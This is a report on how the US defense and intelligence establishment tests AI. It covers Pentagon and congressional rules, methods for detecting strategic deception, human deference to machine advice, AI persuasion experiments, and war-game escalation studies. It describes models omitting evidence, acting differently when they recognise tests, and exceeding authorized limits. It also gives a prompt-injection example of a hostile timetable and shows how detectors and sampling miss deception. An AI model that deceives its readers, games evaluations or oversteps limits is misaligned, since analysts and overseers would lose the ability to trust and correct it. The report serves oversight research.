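Testers also have to try data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad data for the system to learn from, and evasion, in which an attacker disguises an input so that the system misreads it. They must also measure whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. Measuring whether users notice unexpected behavior would help with a drone that turns the wrong way, but not with a selective summary written in good official prose, because nothing in it would look unusual to the user.

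The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice for the earlier stage, when engineers are still building a system.

### Guidance for language models

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) addressed generative AI, which the test office left out. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a toolkit to help the military apply an earlier memorandum, which told the department's organizations how to address the technology's risks in advance. Both documents predate GenAI.mil and the agreements to run commercial models on classified networks.

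A newer rule explicitly requires truthfulness. On October 20, 2026, a Pentagon purchasing official issued contract templates for language models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which relied on DefenseScoop's reporting. The templates carry out a White House budget office policy that models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". Contractors must give the department enough information to judge whether a model complies.

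A deceptive model would break that rule, but the supplier's paperwork may not reveal the deception. A company that has never seen its model mislead anyone can sincerely describe it as truthful. The budget office encourages agencies to apply its policy to national security systems where practicable but does not require it, so the policy may not bind the models that read secret reports about foreign armies.

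### What Congress ordered

Congress sets defense policy each year through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains the broadest instructions on testing. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires the Pentagon to form a team under its chief digital and AI officer and write one assessment framework for all the models it uses. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The team is supposed to test a model more strictly when its intended use is riskier.

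The team must finish the framework by June 1, 2027, and the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. The Pentagon announced its agreements for classified networks in May 2026, so a model that went into use soon afterwards could run for more than a year and a half before the Pentagon had to assess it under the new framework.

The law counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. GenAI.mil easily passes that threshold, but a model used by forty analysts who study one foreign country's leaders would not, even if their work regularly reaches the president. In *The NDAA*, a commentary on the act, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out that the most powerful systems might be available to only a few users and urge Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess those systems.

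The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required a security policy for AI within 180 days. The policy has to address threats from outsiders, including model tampering, supply-chain attacks, which corrupt a product before the customer receives it, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. For example, a hostile railway could add an instruction to its timetable for any AI reader to describe all troop trains as exercises.

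U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) creates a committee of senior officials to plan for AI more advanced than any existing system. The committee's strategy must consider whether people could override such a system. Deception matters here because people are unlikely to override a system that has convinced them nothing is wrong. The committee's report is due on January 31, 2027, and the unclassified part must be public. Basumallik and colleagues write that such committees can force a department to prepare, but can also turn into a box-checking exercise. As of June 30, 2026, they had found no public sign that this one had been set up by its April deadline.

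Separate provisions require each intelligence agency to track qualities such as the efficacy, safety and trustworthiness of its AI systems, and require the agencies to set testing standards together for common uses, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) adds that the NSA must write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

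### What the documents contain on deception

A search of these texts for deception, sabotage and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) found the following passages. None mentions evaluation awareness.

| Document | Closest wording | Where the threat comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Test office manual | "Evasion", a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system | An attacker who fools the AI |
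| Section 1512 | Tampering, prompt injection, corruption | An outsider |
| Section 1533 | Compliance with ethical principles | Not specified |
| Section 1535 | The ability of people to override AI | Advanced AI, or people who misuse it |
| Section 6601, as the Congressional Research Service summarizes it | Theft or sabotage | Hostile states |
| Section 6603, as summarized there | Safety and trustworthiness | Not specified |
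| NSPM-11 | "Intentional or unintentional performance degradation" | Technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks, among others |

Several of these phrases could cover deception, but nothing in the wording requires officials to read them that way. An official could reasonably decide that a model that misleads its users is not trustworthy, or that a model that deliberately does poor work has suffered an "intentional" loss of performance. But a busy test team will usually start with the qualities the rules explicitly mention.

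NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, set a deadline of October 3, 2026, for the standard testing methods it ordered. It allows for methods at different classification levels and calls for publication only "where appropriate", so the public may never see some of them.

Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote in an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations that the Biden administration had sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while NSPM-11 brings that testing inside the national-security agencies. This has an advantage for threat assessment, because an agency can test a model on secret reports that no civilian tester may read. But the officials who judge whether new models are good enough will also be under orders to adopt them "without delay."

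ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes voluntary advice that civilian and military agencies issued in October 2026 for developers whose AI agents take actions nobody asked for and undermine human controls during training or testing.

Classified tests for deception may exist. Before the Pentagon released ChatGPT, the NSA reportedly looked for ways the model might escape its secure environment, so at least one agency has considered what a model might do as well as what attackers might do to it. The public documents show only that the Pentagon has not published a requirement for such tests.

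### A smaller test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at the Pentagon's test office. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says the cuts removed about 74 percent of the staff and nearly 80 percent of the budget. Scanlon (2026), reporting on a Government Accountability Office review of the results in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, wrote that the office went from 126 posts to 30 and later recovered to 45, while the number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173.

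The office now has about four programs for each post, up from about two before the cuts. The manual's procedures for the office to review and approve test plans cover only programs on the list, so they no longer apply to the 92 programs that left it. The auditors warned that systems could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but they did not confirm that any system had failed because of the cuts.

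For language models, the most likely setback is a delay in writing test procedures. The office had promised to extend its manual to generative AI, which requires people with the right skills. Congress has protected part of the testing work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2026 act forbids the secretary to eliminate certain teams that simulate cyberattacks for operational tests without first giving Congress a certification.

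By August 2026 the office had also removed its annual reports from public view, and readers now need a Pentagon identity card to see them. An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a detailed profile of American weaknesses. That worry is reasonable, since a language model can combine scattered facts quickly. But Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross told Hegseth that the public reports help ensure critical deficiencies get fixed. Researchers outside the government have also lost a way to learn which AI systems the office tested and what it found.

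### How developers test for deception

AI companies and independent testing groups have publicly gone further than the Pentagon in testing for strategic deception. One of their methods is to put a model in an invented situation where misleading people would help it reach a goal. In a version for intelligence work, testers might give a model twenty reports about the clerk's border town and ask for a summary. They would add a memorandum saying the agency plans to replace any model whose summaries play down threats. Then they would run the same task many times without the memorandum for comparison.

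The difference between the two omission rates matters more than either rate alone. If the model omits the return booking in 4 percent of summaries without the memorandum and 5 percent with it, the testers have probably found ordinary error. If the rate with the memorandum is 30 percent, the memorandum has changed the model's summaries, although the evidence about the trains is the same.

Critics object that such scenarios are artificial. A model trained on thousands of stories about scheming machines may be continuing the story that the testers began, and an instruction to pursue a goal at all costs strongly encourages misconduct. This is a good reason not to use the rate of misconduct in a test to predict the rate in everyday work. The objection is less reassuring for intelligence agencies, because their archives are full of secrecy, rivalry and deception, which could cue the same behavior.

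A second method compares what a model writes about its reasons with what it does. Many recent models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. If that passage includes the return booking and a decision to leave it out, testers have much stronger evidence than the summary alone. Testers can also check logs of the model's actions, which might show that it opened only eleven documents when it reported reading all twenty. But the written reasoning may be inaccurate, so a passage with no sign of deception does not rule it out.

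Researchers can also inspect the numbers inside a model while it works. They collect answers from the model that they know are true or false, and train a small program to use the internal numbers to tell the two apart. They then run this detector on new answers. It does not depend on the model's self-reports, but it may have learned to detect a trait that merely accompanied the false answers in the examples, such as hesitant wording.

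Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when misleading answers are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is misleading, and the detector catches 95 percent of misleading answers but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. Among 100,000 answers, it will flag 95 of the 100 misleading ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 9 percent of the flags will be right. An analyst who investigates ten flags and finds nothing may start to ignore the rest.

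### When a model recognizes the test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers looked for "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding information relevant to a task, then trained models to reason about rules against such behavior before acting. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions across a varied set of tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

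The researchers concluded that some of this apparently large improvement might come from models recognizing tests, but they could not say how much. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and in one training run the share of cases with such remarks rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The researchers also found that a model behaved better when it treated the situation as a test than when it did not.

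The remarks give only a rough measure of evaluation awareness. A model could recognize a test without saying so in its output, or it could write that it was being tested and still behave as usual. Even so, the result undermines a basic assumption of the Pentagon's manual, that a system which performs well in realistic tests will perform the same way in service. That assumption suits systems such as tank detectors, which do not behave better when they are being tested.

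Test results can change what a company does. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rated the model "Critical" for cyber capabilities, the first of its models to reach that level. That rating measures what the model can do, not whether it reports honestly. Later that month, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters summarized, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits.

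A model can exceed those limits without deceiving anyone, and the public account does not show that GPT-6.1 misled its testers. But the decision is evidence that tests of a model's conduct can find problems serious enough to stop a release. The Pentagon buys from OpenAI and benefits from such tests whether or not it runs its own, but it depends on the company's willingness to lose money by acting on the results.

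### Why 500 clean tests prove little

Suppose a model misleads its readers at random in one case out of 1,000, and testers always notice when it does. The chance that 500 tests all look clean is 0.999^500, or about 61 percent, so testers would probably find nothing and approve the model. If an agency then used it for 10,000 summaries a month, about ten of them would be misleading.

Running more tests solves this version of the problem. About 3,000 random tests give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one misleading answer, and an agency could run that many if software did most of the checking.

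The calculation changes if the model misleads only when it judges a case to be real. Tests that it recognizes will then show no deception, however many the testers run. The table assumes that the model still misleads in one in 1,000 of the cases it judges to be real.

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Chance that 500 tests show nothing | Tests needed for a 95 percent chance of catching it |
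|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | About 3,000 |
| 20.6 percent | 67% | About 3,800 |
| 90 percent | 95% | About 30,000 |
| All | 100% | No number is enough |

The figure in the second row comes from the Apollo and OpenAI study and is included only to show scale. Testing is slightly harder when a model recognizes a fifth of its tests, but a clean result is almost uninformative when it recognizes nearly all of them. Testers may not know which kind of model they have.

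Changing the kind of test can reveal problems that more of the same tests would miss. Testers could draw their questions from the agency's real work, with the same formats and routine attachments, so that the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. They could also concentrate on the subjects where misleading a reader would matter most. If a model slants every report about one foreign leader, and that leader appears in one report out of 1,000, random testing may miss the problem, while ten questions about him would reveal it.

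The surest approach is to check real output after the model enters service. An analyst could compare fifty of last week's summaries with the original reports. The model would have written those summaries during ordinary use, so there would have been no test for it to detect. If the model behaves better when a check seems likely, frequent checks might also improve its behavior in real cases.

### Whether other faults deserve the money first

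A skeptical official could argue that testing for strategic deception is a distraction because ordinary errors already cause harm. Outdated data reportedly led the US military to treat a school in Iran as part of a base, and a chatbot's mistake nearly sent American troops onto a Chinese ship. Bias from training affects many answers at once, and a foreign government can already plant false stories for a model to read. No public case shows a language model strategically deceiving an intelligence agency's analysts.

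A simple example supports this view. Suppose a model makes honest errors in 20 summaries out of 1,000 and deliberately misleads in one. Halving the honest errors would prevent ten bad summaries, while a perfect defense against deception would prevent one. The test office has 45 posts, which forces a choice between the two. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 took an even harder line. Basumallik and colleagues quote its claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend.

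One counterargument is that counting bad summaries treats them all as equally harmful. Accidental errors tend to be scattered, and a careful analyst will catch many of them. Deceptive errors would cluster where they advance the model's goal, and they would be hard to catch because they work only if readers don't notice them. If the model behaves differently during testing, the measured error rate also can't set an upper limit on deception in actual use.

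This reply supports some spending on deception testing but doesn't show that deception should come first. Bias and poisoning can cluster too, and there is much better evidence that they happen. Timing is a stronger reason to start early. The framework that Congress ordered will govern purchases for years, and it would be easy to include a requirement that suppliers hand over their own deception tests and any signs of evaluation awareness. Adding the requirement would be harder after hundreds of offices have built their work around a model, as the Pentagon learned when it took seven months to remove Claude.

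Much of the remaining money could serve both purposes. Comparing real summaries with the original reports would reveal that the flatcars were missing, whether the model omitted them by mistake, an intruder removed them, or the model left them out to achieve some goal.

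## Experiments on whether people defer to machine advice

People can catch a model's errors by comparing its summaries with the original reports, but automation bias makes them less likely to do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable than the person. Researchers have tested for both errors in the general public and, recently, in military cadets, mostly using tasks much simpler than judging whether an army will attack.

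### Nine thousand people and an unidentified aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They began with five practice rounds and learned after each whether they had been right. In the ten test rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

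After most answers, participants received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still in testing. But the researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct, so a "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right than one described as still in testing.

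Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. How often they did so after AI advice depended partly on their background in AI, which the researchers measured by combining familiarity, factual knowledge and experience.

| Measure | Chance of changing an answer at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
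| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew a little about AI were the most willing to follow it. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that this group knew enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognize its limits. The differences are modest, though, and the figures for the most knowledgeable people are uncertain because there were few of them. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a combined scale that ran to about 0.9, and only 25 answered both factual questions correctly.

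These figures also count all changed answers the same way, whether good advice corrected an error or bad advice misled the participant. Another result separates the two by considering only changes that turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Among people who had done poorly in practice, about half of these changes were improvements for those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70 percent for those who knew the most. This is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps people use its advice well.

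Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. An analyst who has studied one army for twenty years might also be harder to sway. But the participants knew how good they were because the researchers had just told them, while an analyst judging intentions may wait years to learn whether she was right.

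Having participants answer before they saw the advice probably also reduced deference, because each then had a judgement of their own to defend. An analyst who starts with a model's draft has no such judgement, and Pfaff's warning about early framing concerns this situation. The experiment did not test what happens when people see the machine's advice before answering.

### Cadets and officers

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. They and a colleague at the US Military Academy at West Point later tested this by giving the same task to 236 cadets in May 2025 (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

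The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent, including rounds in the count even when the AI's advice was correct. When the researchers looked only at rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

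Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became widely used. The cadets were volunteers, 45 percent of those invited, and scored 77 percent in practice, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The researchers adjusted for practice scores but could not adjust for every other difference between a cadet and a student in Sweden or Japan. A participant's background in AI also did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that AI education made the difference.

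There is some evidence on more senior officers, but it concerns what they say they would trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. In a conjoint experiment, the officers judged invented systems whose features varied at random, which let Lushenko estimate how much each feature mattered. Their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

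The commentary *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) reports that service members had doubts about working with AI in an imagined war against a near-equal adversary. Their trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and how closely regulators oversaw it. Lushenko varied nine attributes of the technology, according to a Modern War Institute article of the same title.

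These results make blind enthusiasm about AI among officers seem unlikely. They don't show how officers behave under pressure when a model's answer is the only one available. An officer can sincerely favor strict oversight in a survey and still skip it in that situation.

### Refusing good advice

In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as a reminder that ignoring a machine's output can do as much harm as following it.

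Their own experiment suggests that rejecting correct advice is the more common error. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of the rounds analyzed and civilians in 45.1 percent, and both groups accepted wrong advice far less often. If West Point's training reduced automation bias, it apparently did not make cadets less likely to reject correct advice.

However, the refusal figures may be much too high. According to the article, they count only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those rounds, yet the analysis covers 516. The civilian total is also close to the number expected for all rounds with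 AI advice.

The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. A cadet who was right from the start, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would then count as having refused good advice. This problem affects the comparison between cadets and civilians on wrong advice less, because participants counted as misled only if they changed to the wrong answer. But the claim that refusal is many times more common than deference is doubtful.

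Rejecting machine advice can still lead to more mistakes. Suppose an analyst correctly identifies 70 of 100 vehicles on her own, and software correctly identifies 90. If she always overrules the software, she gets 20 fewer right than if she always accepts its answers. Once testers have measured the software's accuracy on similar images, she can work out that she should usually defer to it.

She has no such measurement when she asks why the railway clerk's sixty vehicles have come to the border, and an experimenter wouldn't have one either. Most tests therefore use aircraft and other objects for which the answer is known.

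### What senior British officials wanted to know

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied a problem closer to those that leaders face. Two government bodies commissioned the study: the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for ministers, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. The researchers spoke to 30 analysts and other officials in interviews and focus groups. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election, using invented results from an AI classification system.

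The officials examined the AI's results more critically than they normally would other intelligence. They were more willing to believe its detection of an event than its explanation of the cause. They thought its output could justify further investigation but was not enough on its own for a high-stakes decision. All of them were uneasy about a system whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted support from sources that did not depend on AI.

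A minority also asked for technical details, including the system's past performance, testing and training. These participants led the discussion and partly shut out colleagues who knew less. One official who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." In a real meeting, the most technically confident person might decide how much weight the AI deserves, even if somebody else knows the adversary better.

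The exercise had no comparison group that received the same conclusions without mention of AI. Its participants also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. The scenario made the AI's role obvious, while a president's one-page article might not mention it. The results show that senior officials can be skeptical when AI is the topic of the meeting, but not that they would notice its influence on an ordinary report.

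Based on the interviews and the exercise, Hughes and colleagues propose that the analyst start with technical measures such as error rates and the origin of the training data, then reduce these to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. The analyst would combine those two qualities into a single "statistical confidence" rating. That rating, alongside the rest of the evidence, would help determine the probability words and the statement of confidence in the finished assessment.

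The aim is to keep the assessment readable, and British analysts already simplify their doubts about human sources in a similar way. But combining accuracy and consistency into a single rating loses information. Suppose one model is right 80 percent of the time every month, while another alternates between 95 and 65 percent. Their averages are equal, but a leader who depends on the second model in a bad month faces nearly twice the risk of error as with the first. A rating that left out this difference would repeat a fault of the Soviet computer model's score. Agencies could avoid this by reporting accuracy and consistency separately when they differ widely.

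The rating also has to come from the kind of task the model will be used for. A year of sorting election posts accurately is no evidence that a model can judge a foreign leader's plans.

For the leader, the researchers recommend a layered presentation:

- The assessment itself should be clear to a reader with no technical training.
- A technical annex should be available to those who ask for it.
- Leaders should be able to have a short expert briefing before a high-stakes meeting.

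They also want standard wording for the limits of AI and guidance on when to mention its use. Most interviewees thought a final product usually needed to state only that AI had been used, since the analyst remains responsible for weighing its faults. One worried that too much detail about a tool could make leaders give it more weight. Both views are sensible for a spell-checker but less convincing when a model chose the evidence, because what it left out may be the leader's best reason to doubt the conclusion.

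### When the machine sets out to persuade

In the aircraft experiment, the adviser gave an answer without arguing for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on what happens when AI argues with people. The UK AI Security Institute supported the experiments, which involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026.

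In three of the experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. Other participants chatted with an AI about a neutral subject to provide a baseline.

The human opponents were well prepared. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

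| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The fourth experiment used small amounts of real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral conversation, canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

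Speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead over the debaters. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12.

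The number of claims mattered more for persuasion than their accuracy. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. An analyst can check claims that these participants could not, but at two minutes per claim, checking 37 claims from a 14-minute conversation would take more than an hour. She would probably check a few and assume the others were similar, which would be a poor assumption if a model had been selective on one point.

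Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Readers with staff and rival sources

A president or a senior analyst generally knows more than these participants. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, 5.4 points compared with 7.0. This is weak evidence that knowledge protects people from AI persuasion, since even the better-informed participants were members of the public. The figures also measure only the gap between AI and human persuaders, so they don't show how far AI could move an expert.

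The format in which a leader receives intelligence should help more. A one-page article cannot contain 37 separate claims or reply to objections within a second. If the AI's advantage comes from volume, the page limit removes much of it. But the analyst who wrote the page may have spent all morning talking with the model, and could pass on a conclusion it persuaded her to accept.

Staff and rival sources offer another protection, which the experiments left out because each participant heard from one persuader and had no colleague to raise the other side. A leader's staff could point out that the clerk's flatcars were booked for a return journey, and one such fact might undo a long argument for war. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that their persuaders were strangers, and that AI's lead might not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts, a group that would include a president's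 own briefer.

This protection fails if the briefer, the military adviser and the analyst all rely on the same assistant. The president would then hear three trusted people agree, which may be more convincing than anything an anonymous chatbot could write.

Leaders' prior beliefs also matter, as the cases of Iraq and Iran showed. In the experiments, 48 percent of the people who opposed a policy before talking to the AI supported it afterwards. A president who has publicly distrusted a foreign government for decades may not change his mind as readily. He would need much less persuasion to accept a warning that fits his suspicions, and his staff may be less eager to challenge it.

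The effects fade, but this is also less reassuring for leaders than for voters, because a leader can order an attack on the day of a briefing, while a voter persuaded in March may change his mind back by November. An AI adviser that made the same case every morning might also keep the effect from fading, but the experiments did not test repeated conversations.

The models had instructions to persuade, which an intelligence agency would have no reason to give its own assistant. The results therefore apply most directly to a model that somebody has tampered with or that is pursuing its own goal. They show that such a model could be very convincing, but not that ordinary assistants usually push users towards a conclusion.

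### Training, labels and explanations

The evidence for training is encouraging but indirect. The cadets did better than the civilians, and the best-informed people in the nine-country survey deferred to AI less than people with a moderate background. But if people with a little knowledge are the most trusting, a one-hour course could move a beginner from healthy doubt to overconfidence. The survey didn't follow anyone through a course, so it can't show whether this happens. An agency could find out by giving its analysts some wrong AI advice before and after training.

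Practice on questions with known answers might help more than lessons about how AI works, since people who did well in the practice rounds were less easily swayed. An agency could have analysts work through old cases that include both good and bad model summaries, then show them which summaries they had wrongly trusted. The coaching given to the debaters trained them to persuade, and nobody has shown that it would help their audience resist.

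Describing a system as well tested can cause misplaced trust. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although its advice was right no more often under that label. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless interpret this as good calibration, because people should put more faith in a tested system. In the nine-country survey, the same label raised the rate of changed answers after AI advice by only about two percentage points.

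The same could happen with "accredited" or "trusted" on a Pentagon platform, where the word may describe a system's security rather than its accuracy. Hughes and colleagues want an accreditation program to also cover robustness and known biases, and they want separate technical approval for each use. An analyst would learn more from a label based on both, provided she could see which task the testers had used.

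Labels that disclose the use of AI seem to have mixed effects. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The British officials became more demanding when they knew AI was involved, but they had an expert in the room and time to ask questions. A label on the false report about the Chinese ship would at least have given commanders a reason to look into it sooner.

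Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that explanations of AI output can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make users think critically about the output and verify it independently work better. A citation to the clerk's note might therefore help only if the analyst opens the note, and a program could require her to do so before it accepts her draft.

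A model's output could also include an uncertainty estimate. But researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, wrote in a study proposal that it was unclear how analysts use such information or how it affects their reliance on the model. An analyst who sees "70 percent confident" might check the output more carefully, or might take the number as proof that the model's analysis already accounts for any doubts.

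A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Improving a model could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. An agency could respond by scheduling checks at random, so that they continue even after a long run of good answers.

This checking uses some of the time the tool was supposed to save, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. If a manager has already filled that time with other work, checking is the easiest thing to drop.

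## Experiments on how language models judge and respond to adversaries

When people stop checking a model's output, any bias in its view of a rival state passes into their assessments. Analysts could correct for a model that always exaggerated danger by the same amount, but they would first have to measure the bias. Several experiments give some idea of what they might find, though most put a model in charge of a country in a simulation and record how much force it uses, which is a different task from assessing a threat.

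### Eight invented countries

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one language model at a time run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Every day the model chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers told it that the actions would have real consequences. They tested five models in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack, or no attack.

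The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. Average scores rose at the start for every model, even in the neutral scenario, where the score for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 went from about 10 to 26. Every model also built up its countries' armed forces. Nuclear attacks were rare. In the neutral scenario, they made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2-Chat, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. The rate was 7 percent for GPT-4-Base, which ended one of its written justifications with "We have it! Let's use it." This version of GPT-4 had not gone through the usual training in safety and following instructions.

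In one run, GPT-3.5 played a country called Red and assessed the threat from its neighbor Purple. It wrote that Purple's new nuclear weapons posed "a significant threat" and ordered a full nuclear attack on Purple. It treated a new capability as a reason to expect danger, much as the KGB's computer model had.

Rivera and colleagues suggested that models may pick up this tendency from the scholarship in their training text, which covers how states escalate more than how they de-escalate. They did not test this idea, and they called their work a proof of concept. The five models they studied are now several generations old.

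### What a short instruction can change

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, to see whether ordinary users could reduce the escalation. In some runs they lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks a less likely next word. In others they added fewer than about 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

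| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.4 | |
| Add a summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.6 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 4.0 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature almost to zero | 3.3 | 48% |
| Ask the model for ways to de-escalate | 2.8 | 57% |

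The model used nuclear weapons about six times in the ten unmodified runs, but not at all with the last of these changes. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

One model in one scenario is limited evidence for that conclusion. The researchers considered Mistral-7B a hard test because it had little safety training and seemed likely to escalate more than the models in the original study. But the unmodified model scored 6.4, lower than GPT-4 (9.8) and GPT-3.5 (20.9) in the same scenario, so if the two sets of scores are comparable, the test was easier than they expected. They also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, and acknowledged that escalation is sometimes the right choice.

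The request for ways to de-escalate more than halved the score, even though it contained no information about the other countries. A similar line in the instructions for an intelligence agency's assistant might make its assessments less alarming even when an adversary was about to attack, and a line about vigilance might make them more alarming.

Lowering the temperature also hides a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model that reads the railway clerk's note would write "exercise" 60 percent of the time and "attack" 40 percent. With the temperature near zero, it will write "exercise" almost every time. An analyst who asks five times and gets the same answer may think the evidence is strong. A low temperature doesn't make different models agree, either. Elbaum and Panter noted that in an earlier benchmark, models varied widely in how much they escalated even though the researchers had set every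 model's temperature to zero.

### Predicting an opponent in a nuclear crisis

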